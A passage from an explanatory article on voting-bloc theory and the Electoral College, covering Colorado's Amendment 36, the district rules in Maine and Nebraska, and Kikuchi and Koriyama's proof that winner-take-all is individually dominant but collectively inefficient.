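With r = 1/2 this is the winner-take-all rule, and with r = 1 members always vote freely in practice. A party of nine with r = 2/3 in effect issues a whip when it splits 6–3, so all nine votes go to the majority's side, and allows a free vote when it splits 5–4.

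Joining is voluntary in this model, so discipline lasts only if every member prefers it to leaving. Eguia (2006), in *Voting Blocs, Coalitions and Parties*, finds that one particular extreme member of each party is the least likely to benefit, so whether a rule can hold the party together depends on that member. A laxer rule can keep together some parties that strict discipline would not, because it lets members vote as they like when they disagree substantially.

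Another obstacle is that a member may do even better by leaving while the others stay. In one of Eguia's examples, a bill needs 51 votes to pass an upper house of 100 members. Fifty liberals support every bill and 20 conservatives oppose every bill. Each of the 30 moderates supports a third of the bills, and each bill has the support of ten moderates. Without blocs, every bill passes with 60 votes. If the 30 moderates and 10 of the conservatives form a bloc, its members oppose each bill by 30 to 10, so the whole bloc votes against it and the bill fails with only the 50 liberal votes. Each moderate then gets the outcome they want on two thirds of the bills instead of one third.

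Suppose, however, that one moderate leaves the bloc. The other 39 members still vote against every bill, so the liberals are one vote short, and the departing moderate can supply the missing vote. That moderate decides every bill and always wins. Discipline benefits the bloc as a whole in this example, but every moderate is tempted to leave while the others stay, and if enough of them leave, the bloc fails.

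#### Polarised preferences

Opposed preferences also affect who forms a bloc with whom. In another of Eguia's examples, members 1 to 3 of a seven-member assembly each support a proposal with a chance of 1/4, and members 4 to 7 each support it with a chance of 3/4. The table gives each member's chance of getting the result they prefer.

| Blocs | Members 1–3 | Member 4 | Members 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
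| None | 57% | 69% | 69% |
| Only 5–7 | 42% | 76% | 75% |
| Only 1–3 | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 45% | over 85% | 69% |

Members 1 to 3 and members 5 to 7 each gain from forming a bloc, whether or not the other side has one. But when both sides form blocs, members 1 to 3 are much worse off than with no blocs, and members 5 to 7 are very slightly worse off. Only member 4 gains, staying independent and settling the result whenever the two blocs oppose each other. Joining members 5 to 7 would lower member 4's chance to 78%.

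Polarisation helps blocs form here because each side wants to keep its own stray votes from letting the other side win. A legislator loses less by following colleagues who usually share his or her views than by following opponents. In Eguia's nine-member example, four members lean one way, four lean the other and one is in the middle. When three from one side form a bloc, their chance of success rises from 59.0% to 63.6%. A member from the opposite side who joined them would see his or her chance fall from 48.8% to 43.4%.

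For an assembly of this kind, Eguia proves that the stable result is two small blocs, one on each side, with independents between them. In general, a stable bloc never has a majority by itself. A majority bloc leaves outsiders with no influence, so if they can join freely, they have a strong reason to do so and dilute its members' power.

Eguia finds, however, that discipline becomes harder to keep as the two parties move further apart. A party of very extreme members can hold together only if it lets them vote freely as soon as two of them disagree with the party line. This is probably because members are tempted to leave. If colleagues almost always agree, a member's vote hardly ever changes the party's position, so joining brings little benefit, and the member must vote with the party even on the rare occasions when he or she disagrees. Polarisation therefore helps to explain why blocs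 form on opposite sides, but not why strict discipline would survive in a party of extremists.

Eguia also applied the theory to the 419 non-unanimous decisions of the US Supreme Court between 1995 and 2004. For each possible set of blocs, he worked out which decisions would have gone the other way, and counted each reversal as a gain for the justices who had dissented and a loss for the rest. The only stable arrangement had two blocs, one made up of three of the four liberal justices and the other of the conservatives William Rehnquist, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. This is evidence that blocs would have benefited their members, but not that the justices formed them. Eguia also assumed that justices care only about who wins, although the reasoning in an opinion often matters as much to them.

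### Real votes are not coin flips

Much of the work on voting power, including Gelman's formula for the best bloc, assumes that voters choose independently and are equally likely to vote either way. If they did, elections with many voters would be extremely close. The typical margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so a state with a hundred times as many voters as another would typically have a margin one tenth as large.

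Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested that prediction. They fitted a power of n to the margins of the presidential vote in every state from 1960 to 2000 and found an exponent of −0.16, whereas the coin-flip model predicts −0.5. They also examined elections to American state legislatures, the US House and the US Senate, and national elections in Europe, and in every case the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Large electorates have slightly closer elections than small ones, but the difference is much smaller than the model predicts.

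They attribute the difference to swings in opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and these movements don't cancel out however many voters there are. To check this, they took presidential results by congressional district, removed each year's national swing and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. With local connections and common swings gone, the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what coin flips would give.

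This undermines the square-root law as practical advice. If margins hardly depend on group size, a voter's chance of deciding a group's vote falls roughly as 1/n, and weights proportional to population give people in different groups about equal power. Square-root weights would then be unfair to large groups. The advantage Banzhaf calculated for New Yorkers also largely disappears. In forecasts for presidential elections from 1952 to 1992, the chance of casting the deciding vote varied little with state size and was slightly higher in the very smallest states. Kirsch (2006) also examined what happens to the law when its assumption of independent voters fails.

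Defenders of the older measures reply that a constitution shouldn't depend on how people currently vote. The economist Dennis Leech argued that every voter has the right to choose either option, so a measure of power should count every possible combination equally. Gelman and colleagues accept that the rules should ignore passing political patterns, but answer that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model in which neighbours tend to vote alike can treat every voter the same, and it fits elections much better. This argument is persuasive when the aim is to choose weights for real populations. Banzhaf's count still describes what the rules alone allow, which is a narrower question.

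Gelman had already limited the bloc theory to legislatures and committees, because votes in large electorates are too closely related to model as independent coin flips. Even for a legislature, the figure of 1.4√n applies to an idealised assembly and does not predict how large parties will be. Strong common swings also make blocs matter less, because fewer votes are close enough for a bloc to change the result.

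The central conflict between blocs and the assembly remains even if votes aren't modelled as coin flips. For any set of votes, majority rule satisfies at least as many people as any arrangement of blocs. Eguia models legislators with unequal and possibly related preferences, and proves that any set of them can raise its members' total expected success by forming a bloc, if the rest of the assembly keeps its arrangements unchanged. Discipline can still fail, because the gain may be unequal and some members may lose. That obstacle disappears when a group's membership is fixed and it judges rules by its members' average payoff, as in the general theorem of 2023.

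## What happens to a state that changes its rule alone

A state's membership is fixed, so its choice is simpler than a legislator's choice of party. It can keep the winner-take-all rule, or give it up and hope that other states follow. On 2 November 2004, Colorado's voters faced this choice in Amendment 36, a citizens' proposal to divide the state's nine electors in proportion to the popular vote.

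### Colorado's Amendment 36

The proposal's text, *Amendment 36 Selection of Presidential Electors*, set each candidate's number of electors by multiplying their share of the vote by nine and rounding to the nearest whole number. If the total was above nine, the candidate with the fewest votes among those due an elector lost electors first. If it was below nine, the leading candidate received the remaining electors. For example, vote shares of 48.5%, 47% and 4.5% give four, four and zero electors after rounding, so the leader would receive the ninth, for a total of five.

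In a two-candidate race, a candidate with between 50% and 61% of the vote would win by five electors to four. The winner's share in Colorado usually fell in that range. The amendment was also meant to apply to the presidential election held on the same day. George W. Bush won all nine of Colorado's electors in that election. The campaign book Every Vote Equal calculates that under the amendment he would have won five and John Kerry four.

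The Legislative Council of the Colorado General Assembly (2004) set out the main arguments in a booklet for voters. Supporters said that electors should reflect the whole statewide vote, and that more people would turn out if their votes could affect the result. They also expected minor parties to pay more attention to Colorado in the hope of winning an elector. Opponents said a state that nearly always split 5–4 would probably become the least influential in the country, because candidates could gain only one or two electors there. They also said that if minor parties won electors, the candidates might all fall short of a national majority of electors, and the House of Representatives would then choose the president.

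Katy Atkinson, who led Coloradans Against a Really Stupid Idea, argued that candidates would have no reason to campaign in a state where they could win four electors by doing nothing. She also expected Colorado to lose influence in Congress on issues such as public land use and base closures, because it would have only "one net vote" to Arizona's ten (The Washington Times, 2004). Julie Brown, who led the campaign for the change, answered that winner-take-all already made candidates ignore Republicans in California and Democrats in Texas.

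Both sides also saw that the amendment could help a party. Colorado leaned Republican, and a spokesman for the state's Republicans said Democrats wanted to take four electors from Bush, according to WORLD's *Electoral challenge*. He pointed out that the backers had declined to propose the same change in California, where Democrats would have lost electors. A wealthy Californian, J. Jorge Klor de Alva, had given the Colorado campaign almost $700,000.

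The amendment also faced a legal objection. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Make Your Vote Not Count* argued that under Article II only the legislature, not a ballot measure, could make the change. The amendment tried to meet this by declaring that the people were acting as the legislature. It also let the actual legislature change the method later, so a yes vote would not have committed Colorado to proportional allocation for long.

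An early poll put the amendment ahead by 51% to 37%. It lost with 34.78% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 36, Division of Electoral Votes Initiative (2004)*. The defeat is what the theory would predict, but it isn't strong evidence that voters were protecting their state's influence, because they had also heard that the measure was a partisan scheme, that outsiders were paying for it and that it could end in court.

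### How much influence Coloradans would have lost

In *A power measure analysis of Amendment 36 in Colorado*, Beisbart and Bovens (2008) compared the existing system with two alternatives, one in which only Colorado split its electoral votes proportionally and one in which every state did. They measured voting power first by treating every vote as a coin flip and then by using voting patterns from real elections. They also judged each change from Colorado's point of view and from an impartial one. The table compares each alternative with the existing system.

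| How people vote | Point of view | Only Colorado changes | Every state changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Colorado | Worse | Better |
| Coin flips | Impartial | Worse | Worse |
| Real voting patterns | Colorado | Worse | Worse, with some qualifications |
| Real voting patterns | Impartial | Worse | Better |

A rough calculation shows why Coloradans would lose voting power by changing their rule alone. If votes are coin flips, a Coloradan's vote affects the result only when the rest of the state is evenly split, which is equally likely under either rule. Under winner-take-all, nine electors then depend on that vote. Under the amendment, the vote decides only which candidate gets five electors and which gets four, so one elector depends on it, and Atkinson's "one net vote" is accurate in this case. With the weights used in 2004, a bloc of nine electors would decide the presidency about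 7% of the time, and a single elector about 0.8% of the time. Each Coloradan would therefore lose about eight ninths of their voting power.

Real elections are less close than coin flips, but that doesn't help much. In a two-candidate race, the amendment would create nine vote shares at which one elector changes hands, about 11 percentage points apart. If every result from 0% to 100% were equally likely, a voter would be nine times as likely to decide who wins an elector, which would make up for moving only one elector instead of nine. But a Colorado candidate rarely gets less than 39% or more than 61%, so in practice only the point at 50% matters.

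The same method helps explain why Colorado might gain if every state changed. If all states rounded their electors as the amendment required, then under coin-flip voting a state with an even number of electors would almost always split them equally, and a state with an odd number would give one candidate a lead of one. In 2004, 34 of the 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) had an odd number. Colorado would be one of these 34, all with equal power, and its one-elector lead would decide the presidency about 14% of the time, twice as often as its nine electors do now. Voters in the other 17 states, including Texas and Ohio, would have almost no power. This fits both coin-flip results in the last column of the table.

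That advantage depends on an artificial model, so results based on real voting patterns are a better guide. They suggest that a general change would be good for the country but probably not for Colorado. One likely reason is that Colorado was more closely contested than many states, and winner-take-all favours voters in close states.

Colorado would hurt itself by giving up winner-take-all alone, and Beisbart and Bovens found that the change would not help the country either, judged by impartial standards. The second result is more surprising, because in Gelman's model of blocs, a voter who stays out of a bloc helps the assembly as a whole. Kikuchi and Koriyama describe two of the standards Beisbart and Bovens used. One is how unequally voting power is distributed among citizens. The other is the mean majority deficit, which is the losing candidate's popular-vote lead averaged over all elections,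 counting zero for any election without an inversion.

### Why a majority of the state's voters lose

Hummel (2011), cited by Kikuchi and Koriyama, found that when one state alone switches to casting its votes proportionally, a majority of that state's voters end up worse off. Voters in other states may gain or lose.

An example with two candidates and a change that affects no votes elsewhere shows the central reason. Suppose 55% of Coloradans prefer candidate X. Winner-take-all adds nine to X's lead in electors, and the amendment adds one. If X trails by five electors in the rest of the country, X wins by four under winner-take-all but loses by four under the amendment. The result also reverses if X trails by three or seven. If X trails by one or nine, one of the two rules produces a tie.

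The change can never turn a loss for X into a win, because a proportional split can't give X more electors than winner-take-all does. Whenever it changes who becomes president, it disappoints 55% of Coloradans and pleases 45%. Voters may not know before the election which group they will be in, but anyone who expects to side with the state's majority more than half the time has reason to oppose the change.

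Whether the change helps voters in other states depends on whom they support. Four electors from Colorado would have pleased Kerry voters in Ohio but not Bush voters there. If Colorado's majority had been Democratic, the change would have helped Bush voters instead.

This argument assumes that people care only about who becomes president. A Coloradan who values proportional allocation for its own sake, or who hopes that other states will copy it, could reasonably accept the loss.

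### Maine and Nebraska

Two states have given up winner-take-all and kept their new rule. Maine enacted the district method in 1969 and first used it in 1972, and Nebraska enacted it in 1991 and first used it in 1992. The statewide winner gets two electors, and the winner of each congressional district gets one. Maine has two districts and Nebraska three.

Supporters in Maine worried about three-way races like the one in 1968, in which a candidate could take all of a state's electors with little more than a third of the vote. In Nebraska, Democratic state senator DiAnna Schimek sponsored the law, hoping that districts would bring presidential candidates to a state they usually ignored, and Democratic governor Ben Nelson signed it. Nebraska normally voted Republican for president, so Democrats had little to lose. The same was true of the Michigan Democrats who introduced districts in 1891.

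The district rule limits how far a state can divide its electors. Miller (2009) explains in *A Priori Voting Power and the U.S. Electoral College* that a candidate who wins the state must also win at least one of its districts. Maine can therefore split its electors only 4–0 or 3–1, and the statewide winner in Nebraska always gets at least three of the five electors.

Under coin-flip voting, this rule reduces voters' power much less than Amendment 36 would have. A tie is more likely in a district than in a state, because a district has fewer voters. If p is the chance of a statewide tie, the chance of a tie in one of Nebraska's three districts is about √3 × p. A Nebraskan's vote therefore moves, on average, 2p + √3p = 3.73p electors, compared with 5p under winner-take-all. One state's electors are few compared with the likely national lead, so a voter's power is roughly proportional to this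 average.

| State and rule | Electors moved under winner-take-all | Electors moved under the other rule | Power kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Amendment 36 | 9p | 1p | 11% |
| Nebraska, districts | 5p | 3.73p | 75% |
| Maine, districts | 4p | 3.41p | 85% |

In practice, Republicans win Nebraska easily, so an individual vote has almost no chance of deciding the statewide result. The second district, around Omaha, is closely divided, so a voter there probably has more chance of deciding an elector under the district rule than under winner-take-all. But the district rule also means that Nebraska's Republican majority risks losing one elector. The rule can therefore increase some Nebraskans' power while lowering the state's payoff, which measures how often its members get the president they prefer.

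Under their current district rules, neither Maine nor Nebraska split its electors until 2008, when Barack Obama won Nebraska's Omaha district. Joe Biden won that district in 2020 and Kamala Harris won it in 2024. Donald Trump won Maine's northern second district in 2016, 2020 and 2024, while his opponents won the state as a whole. In 2020 and 2024 the two splits cancelled out, so each party had as many electors as it would have had under winner-take-all in both states.

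#### Nebraska's attempts to change back

Nebraska's legislators have tried several times to restore winner-take-all. Nelson vetoed such bills in 1995 and 1997. After the 2008 election, Miller noted that the Republican-dominated legislature might make the change, but a 2016 bill failed when its supporters got only 32 of the 33 votes they needed to end a filibuster in the state's single 49-member chamber.

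In 2024, Omaha's elector could have decided the presidency. If Harris had won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin but no other closely contested state, that elector would have given her exactly 270 votes. If it had gone to Trump instead, the election would have been tied 269–269. Trump and Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, called for a return to winner-take-all in April, but supporters didn't have enough votes. They tried again in September. Mike McDonnell, an Omaha state senator who had recently left the Democrats for the Republicans, announced that he would not support a change before the election, and Pillen did not call a special session.

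In April 2024 Maureen Terry, the Democratic majority leader in Maine's House of Representatives, said that if Nebraska changed its rule to help Trump, Maine's legislature would have to act to restore fairness. If both states had returned to winner-take-all, Democrats would probably have made up for the elector lost in Nebraska by gaining one in Maine.

Such a threat can discourage a state from changing its rule, but only if the other state has time to respond. Maine's laws normally take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, so by late September an ordinary bill could not have taken effect before the November election. The September attempt was therefore more dangerous to Democrats than the April attempt.

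Pillen requested another bill in 2025. That April, 31 senators voted to end the filibuster and 18 voted against, so the bill fell two votes short.

### Voters or parties?

Nebraska's attempts to return to winner-take-all fit both explanations that applied to the early states. The change would give more weight to the state's Republican majority and more electors to the Republican Party. The timing suggests that party advantage mattered more, because the pressure to change grew when one particular elector looked likely to decide whether Trump won, while the benefit to the state's majority would have been much the same in any close national election.

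Maine's threat is also hard to explain as an attempt to gain influence. A legislature that wanted only to increase its voters' influence would have returned to winner-take-all regardless of what Nebraska did, because that rule is weakly dominant. Maine's Democrats instead made their move depend on Nebraska's, as a party would if it cared about the national total.

Proposals to divide electors in other states give clearer evidence of party motives. After 2010, Republican legislators in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Virginia, which had all voted for Obama, proposed dividing their states' electors. One Pennsylvania plan, which the Center for Politics analysed, would have given two electors to the statewide winner and divided the rest proportionally. Each plan would have reduced the weight behind the candidate most of the state's voters preferred and helped its sponsors' party, but none became law.

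Most states avoid this conflict because the party that controls the legislature usually expects to win the state's presidential vote. According to the Cato Institute, 97.7% of the 2,238 results states reported from 1788 to 2016 gave all the state's electoral votes to one candidate. The conflict appears mainly when a party controls the legislature of a state it expects to lose, and even then its plans to change the rule often fail. This may be partly because a party that hopes to win the state in future doesn't want to give away electors it might then need.

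Maine and Nebraska's decision to keep their rules is consistent with the theory, because a rule can be weakly dominant even if a group gains very little by adopting it. Under coin-flip voting, one elector decides the presidency less than 1% of the time. A few legislators with other priorities can easily block a change that brings so small a gain, especially where a bill needs a two-thirds majority.

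The district rule also gives some voters a reason to defend it. National Popular Vote (2021), a group that campaigns for choosing the president by the nationwide vote, observes that recent campaigns paid attention to the Omaha district and ignored Nebraska's other two. National Popular Vote (2024) makes the same point about northern Maine. Opponents of proportional allocation in Colorado feared losing the candidates' attention, but a close district can attract attention in a state that one party wins easily. Omaha's senators therefore have a local reason to keep the rule, even if their party would gain from repeal.

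Repeal may now be harder in Nebraska. Dunker (2026) reported after the November election, in *With no supermajority, Nebraska lawmakers eager to find compromise on big challenges*, that Republicans will hold 30 seats when the next legislature convenes in 2027. Even if every Republican voted for winner-take-all, the party would need three more votes to end a filibuster.

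## The general proof that winner-take-all is best for each group and bad for all

Colorado's voters faced the same conflict as the three groups with weights 10, 8 and 5, but each of these cases depends on its own numbers. Kikuchi and Koriyama first proved in a 2019 discussion paper that the conflict arises for almost any set of groups, weights and opinions. The version Kikuchi and Koriyama published in 2023 states exactly when it arises. Their main theorem has three parts:

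- Winner-take-all is weakly dominant for every group if, and only if, no group holds more than half the total weight.
- Under the same condition, and only then, some other rule profile Pareto dominates the one in which every group uses winner-take-all.
- The all-proportional profile and the popular vote are both Pareto efficient, meaning that no other profile makes one group better off without making another worse off.

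### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's only assumption about opinion is that every combination of vote margins is possible and that the margins vary continuously, so an exact tie inside a group has no real chance.

The combinations don't have to be equally likely. A state can lean heavily towards one party, as long as it has any chance of voting the other way. Margins can also move together, as they do when a recession turns voters in every state against the president. The main objection to the square-root law, which was that real voters don't behave like independent coin flips, therefore doesn't apply to the theorem.

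The assumption excludes groups that always have identical margins and groups whose members always agree with one another. It also doesn't determine how much the groups lose under winner-take-all. If strong disagreement between groups is possible but extremely rare, they still lose, but the loss may be tiny.

Groups can choose any rule, on the one condition that more support for an option among a group's members never reduces the weight the group gives it. In the working paper, Kikuchi and Koriyama dropped even this condition, so a group could, for example, give all its weight to the option its minority preferred. Winner-take-all was still weakly dominant, so the result doesn't depend on limiting the rules groups can choose.

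### Why no other rule is better for a single group

Consider one group after its members have voted. Its margin is θ, and the other groups together give option +1 a lead of S, which is negative if they favour −1. If the group divides its weight w with a margin of x, it adds w·x to that lead. Its expected payoff is then

θ × [P(w·x + S > 0) − P(w·x + S < 0)]

where P stands for probability. The first probability is the chance that +1 wins, and the second is the chance that −1 wins.

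Suppose θ is positive, so most members want +1. Increasing x can only raise the first probability and lower the second, or leave them unchanged. The group therefore does best with x = 1, which puts its whole weight behind +1. If θ is negative, the same reasoning gives x = −1. This is the winner-take-all rule.

The size of the majority doesn't affect this choice. A group that splits 51–49 gains little from winning, but it loses nothing by using its full weight, because doing so harms only members of other groups.

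Correlation between groups doesn't change a group's best choice either. If a state's voters have swung towards +1, voters elsewhere have probably done the same, so the state can infer something about S from its own margin. But whatever the value of S, adding weight to +1 either helps +1 or makes no difference.

This shows that winner-take-all is never worse than another rule. To be weakly dominant, it must also do better than each other rule in at least one situation. Kikuchi and Koriyama use the case where every other group uses the proportional rule. The other groups' lead for either side can then be any size up to their combined weight. If the group holds no more than half the total weight, any part of its weight might decide the result, so a rule that holds some of it back will sometimes lose a vote that winner-take-all would have won.

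In the 10-8-5 example, suppose B and C use the proportional rule and all margins are equally likely and independent. If 55% of A's members want +1, A's votes give +1 a lead of 10 under winner-take-all and 1 under the proportional rule. A's choice of rule changes the decision when B and C together favour −1 by between 1 and 10 votes, which happens 41% of the time. If 95% of A's members want +1, the proportional rule gives a lead of 9, and the choice changes the decision only about 2% of the time. Averaged over all possible margins, A's payoff is 0.472 with winner-take-all and 0.358 with the proportional rule.

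### What the groups lose together

The loss is easiest to see with two groups of equal weight. Suppose 95% of one group want +1 and 51% of the other want −1. If both use winner-take-all, their weights cancel out and a coin toss decides the outcome, so the 95% are as likely to lose as the 51%.

Both groups would gain from agreeing in advance that the larger margin wins whenever they disagree. If all margins are equally likely and independent, the larger of the two averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3. Compared with a coin toss, a group therefore gains 2/3 on average when it prevails and loses 1/3 when it yields. The groups disagree in half of all votes, and each prevails in half of those, so each group's payoff rises by

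1/4 × 2/3 − 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12

This raises it from 0.250 to 0.333. The groups don't need to negotiate over each vote, because the group with the larger margin decides under the proportional rule.

With more groups, the gain comes from the same kind of trade. Each group yields in votes where its members are nearly evenly divided, and in return it prevails more often in votes where they are nearly united. Winner-take-all prevents this trade because each group casts all its weight for one side, however narrow its majority.

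### Which rule profiles are efficient

A profile is Pareto efficient if no such trade remains. To find all the efficient profiles, Kikuchi and Koriyama give each group a number q, zero or greater, that sets how much its payoff counts. They then look for the decisions that maximise the sum of the payoffs weighted by q.

Each group's payoff is the expected value of θ · d, and the decision d is the same for everyone. The weighted sum is therefore

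q₁π₁ + q₂π₂ + … + qₙπₙ = E[d × (q₁θ₁ + q₂θ₂ + … + qₙθₙ)]

Since d can only be +1 or −1, the product is largest when d has the same sign as the sum in brackets. So the best decision in every vote is the sign of a weighted sum of the margins.

The groups can produce exactly these decisions if each uses a rule of the form

φ(θ) = λθ

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from group to group. If each group sets λ in proportion to q/w, its weight cancels out and its contribution to the final sum is proportional to qθ. Kikuchi and Koriyama call this a generalised proportional profile. The ordinary proportional profile is the case where λ = 1 for every group. The popular vote makes the same decisions as a profile in which each group's λ is proportional to its population divided by its weight.

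They prove that a profile is Pareto efficient if and only if it makes the same decisions as some generalised proportional profile, except perhaps in cases with probability zero.

Every generalised proportional profile is efficient, meaning that no other profile can make one group better off without making another worse off. A generalised proportional profile has the largest possible weighted sum of payoffs. Any profile that makes different decisions has a smaller sum, so it must leave at least one group worse off.

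A chart with one group's payoff on each axis shows why there are no other efficient profiles. Each profile is a point on the chart. The groups could also choose between two profiles by lottery, which would let them reach any point on the straight line between the two, so the area of achievable payoffs has no dents. At any point on its upper-right edge, where neither group can gain unless the other loses, a straight line can touch the area without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives values of q for which the point has the largest weighted sum, so a generalised proportional profile reaches it. The same argument works for any number of groups. The groups don't need a lottery, because a generalised proportional profile reaches every point on the edge.

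#### Why winner-take-all is not one of them

Suppose the winner-take-all profile made the same decisions as some generalised proportional profile. Then at least two groups, say A and B, would need a positive λ, because otherwise a single group would decide every vote.

Suppose the groups vote twice, and every group other than A and B is almost evenly divided and leans the same way both times. In the first vote, A is almost unanimous for +1 and B leans very slightly towards −1. In the second, A leans very slightly towards +1 and B is almost unanimous for −1. If the margins are extreme enough, the generalised proportional profile chooses +1 in the first vote and −1 in the second.

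Under winner-take-all, however, the result is the same in both votes, because each group's majority is on the same side both times. The two profiles therefore make different decisions, and the winner-take-all profile can't be efficient. Some other profile must Pareto dominate it.

### Florida, New York and Wyoming

The proof shows that a better profile exists but doesn't identify it. Neither of the obvious candidates, the all-proportional profile and the popular vote, necessarily benefits every group. Kikuchi and Koriyama show this with an imaginary union of three states, using their 2020 electoral votes. They assume that the states' margins are independent and that all margins are equally likely.

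| State | Weight | Voting-age population | All winner-take-all | All proportional | λ = 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 29 | 15.0 million | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.271 |
| New York | 29 | 13.7 million | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.271 |
| Wyoming | 3 | 0.4 million | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.271 |
| Average per person | | | 0.250 | 0.328 | 0.271 |

Under winner-take-all, any two states outvote the third, so Wyoming's 3 votes count as much as Florida's 29. Each state's payoff is 0.250, for the same reason as in the 10-8-5 example.

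Under the proportional rule, Florida and New York have almost the same payoffs as if Wyoming didn't exist. Wyoming's votes matter only when the two large states nearly cancel each other out, which happens about 5% of the time. Under winner-take-all, Wyoming's votes matter whenever the large states disagree, which is half the time, so Wyoming would refuse a change to the proportional rule.

The 2019 version of the paper has an even more lopsided example, with weights of 49, 49 and 2. Members of the smallest group get their preferred option 62.5% of the time under winner-take-all but only about 50.7% under the proportional rule, barely above the 50% that a coin toss would give them.

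The popular vote would be even worse for Wyoming, reducing its payoff to about 0.01, because Wyoming would also lose the advantage of having more electors per person than the large states. The popular vote has the highest average payoff per person, at 0.329, which is a good argument for it but doesn't mean that every state would gain. Both the popular vote and the proportional profile are efficient, so no profile improves on either for everyone, but that doesn't mean everyone prefers them to winner-take-all.

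#### The profile that benefits all three states

If each state sets λ = 1/w, it contributes θ to the final sum, so the three margins count equally. The result then differs from winner-take-all only when one state opposes the other two and its margin is larger than theirs combined, which happens in one vote out of eight.

In those votes, the lone state's margin averages 0.75 and the other two average 0.25 each. Reversing the result changes a state's payoff by twice its margin, so the lone state gains 1.5 on average and each of the others loses 0.5. Any given state is the lone one in 1/24 of all votes and one of the other two in 1/12. Its payoff is therefore

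0.250 + 1.5 × 1/24 − 0.5 × 1/12 = 0.271

Each state loses about 0.042 by yielding when its own majority is small and gains about 0.063 by prevailing when its majority is large.

Other profiles also make all three states better off than winner-take-all does. If Florida and New York count equally, Wyoming's margin can count between about 0.90 and 1.19 times as much as a large state's. The large states' payoffs rise to 0.281 at the lower end, where Wyoming gains nothing, and Wyoming's payoff rises to 0.309 at the upper end, where the large states gain nothing. The states therefore have reason to agree on abandoning winner-take-all but to disagree about what should replace it.

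Cloléry and Koriyama (2020) write in *Trapped by the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a policy brief for general readers, that all citizens would be better off if every state used a weighted proportional rule. In this example, the average citizen of each state is better off, but only slightly. A payoff of 0.271 instead of 0.250 means that a citizen gets the preferred result about 63.5% of the time instead of 62.5%.

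The improvement also isn't obviously fair. It counts the margin of Wyoming's 422,000 adults as heavily as that of Florida's 15 million, because Wyoming already has that much influence under winner-take-all and would be worse off with much less. Almost everyone in the three states lives in Florida or New York and would do better under the ordinary proportional rule. A Pareto-dominant change gives nobody a reason to veto it, but it need not be the change that helps the most people.

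The rule would also be awkward in practice. If Wyoming divided its three votes proportionally, Florida would have to divide its 29 votes almost evenly however its residents voted. A 60–40 result in Florida would become a split of 14.8 to 14.2, which is impossible with whole electors.

### A group with more than half the weight

A group that holds more than half the weight can decide every vote by itself, and then there is no dilemma. Suppose A has 10 votes, B has 5 and C has 4, and margins are again independent and equally likely.

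| Rule profile | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All winner-take-all | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| All proportional | 0.432 | 0.167 | 0.133 |

The proportional rule hurts A, though by less than it helps B and C. Under winner-take-all, the decision always matches the preference of A's majority, so no profile can make A better off, and any profile that leads to different decisions makes A worse off. The winner-take-all profile is therefore Pareto efficient. It leads to the same decisions as a generalised proportional profile in which λ is positive for A and zero for B and C.

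The theorem's second part applies to a parliament only when no disciplined party has a majority. This condition matters more in parliaments than in the Electoral College, where California, the largest state, has only a tenth of the electors. In a parliament, a party with a majority of the seats can pass whatever it wants if its members all follow the whip. The smaller parties may have good reason to call this unfair, but they can't propose rules that would also make the majority party, as a group, better off.

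The 2023 version also covers a group with exactly half the weight, which earlier versions left out. Winner-take-all is still weakly dominant for that group, and some other profile still Pareto dominates the winner-take-all profile. The two groups of equal weight are an example.

### When members care unequally

When some members care more than others, θ can stand for the group's benefit if +1 wins, written U⁺, minus its benefit if −1 wins, written U⁻. Kikuchi and Koriyama show that the group's expected benefit is then

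π/2 + a constant

No rule can change the constant, so whatever maximises π also maximises the group's expected benefit. Both parts of the dilemma remain. U⁺ and U⁻ don't have to be averages, since a group could, for instance, judge a result by how it affects its worst-off member.

The best rule, however, may no longer be ordinary winner-take-all. Suppose 60% of members would each gain 0.2 if +1 won, and the other 40% would each gain 0.9 if −1 won. Then U⁺ is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and U⁻ is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so θ is −0.24. The group does best by giving its whole weight to −1, although most of its members prefer +1.

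To follow this rule, the group would have to know how strongly its members feel, which an ordinary ballot doesn't record. If the group knows only how many members are on each side, following the majority is best as long as the larger side usually has more at stake in total. That seems a reasonable assumption for most elections, but less so for a measure that greatly affects a small minority.

### What the theorem adds to earlier work

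Earlier researchers had found, in narrower settings, that groups gain from winner-take-all. Beisbart and Bovens compared it with one alternative for Colorado, using the actual electoral votes. Hummel assumed either a particular pattern of correlation between voters or fixed weights in the other states, and Gelman and Eguia studied blocs in particular kinds of assembly. Kikuchi and Koriyama's proof covers any weights, almost any pattern of opinion and every rule that meets the model's condition.

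Kikuchi and Koriyama's account of the efficient profiles is the more original contribution. It was already clear that the popular vote satisfies the most people, but a state such as Wyoming could object that it would lose by switching from winner-take-all. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that there is always some profile under which no group loses by switching, and that any efficient profile must respond to the size of the groups' margins. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) extends the conflict between incentives and efficiency beyond weighted voting to a much wider class of collective decisions.

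The theorem covers only votes between two options. This suits a legislature voting on whether to pass a bill, although it leaves out how the bill came to be proposed. With three or more candidates, members may have reason to vote for someone with a better chance of winning than their favourite, so a group's best rule depends on how its members respond to that rule. The theorem therefore doesn't show what Maine should have done about the three-way races that worried its legislators in 1969.

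### When the people who choose the rule have other aims

A more serious objection is that the people who choose a group's rule may put their party ahead of the average payoff of the group's members, as the record of the states suggests.

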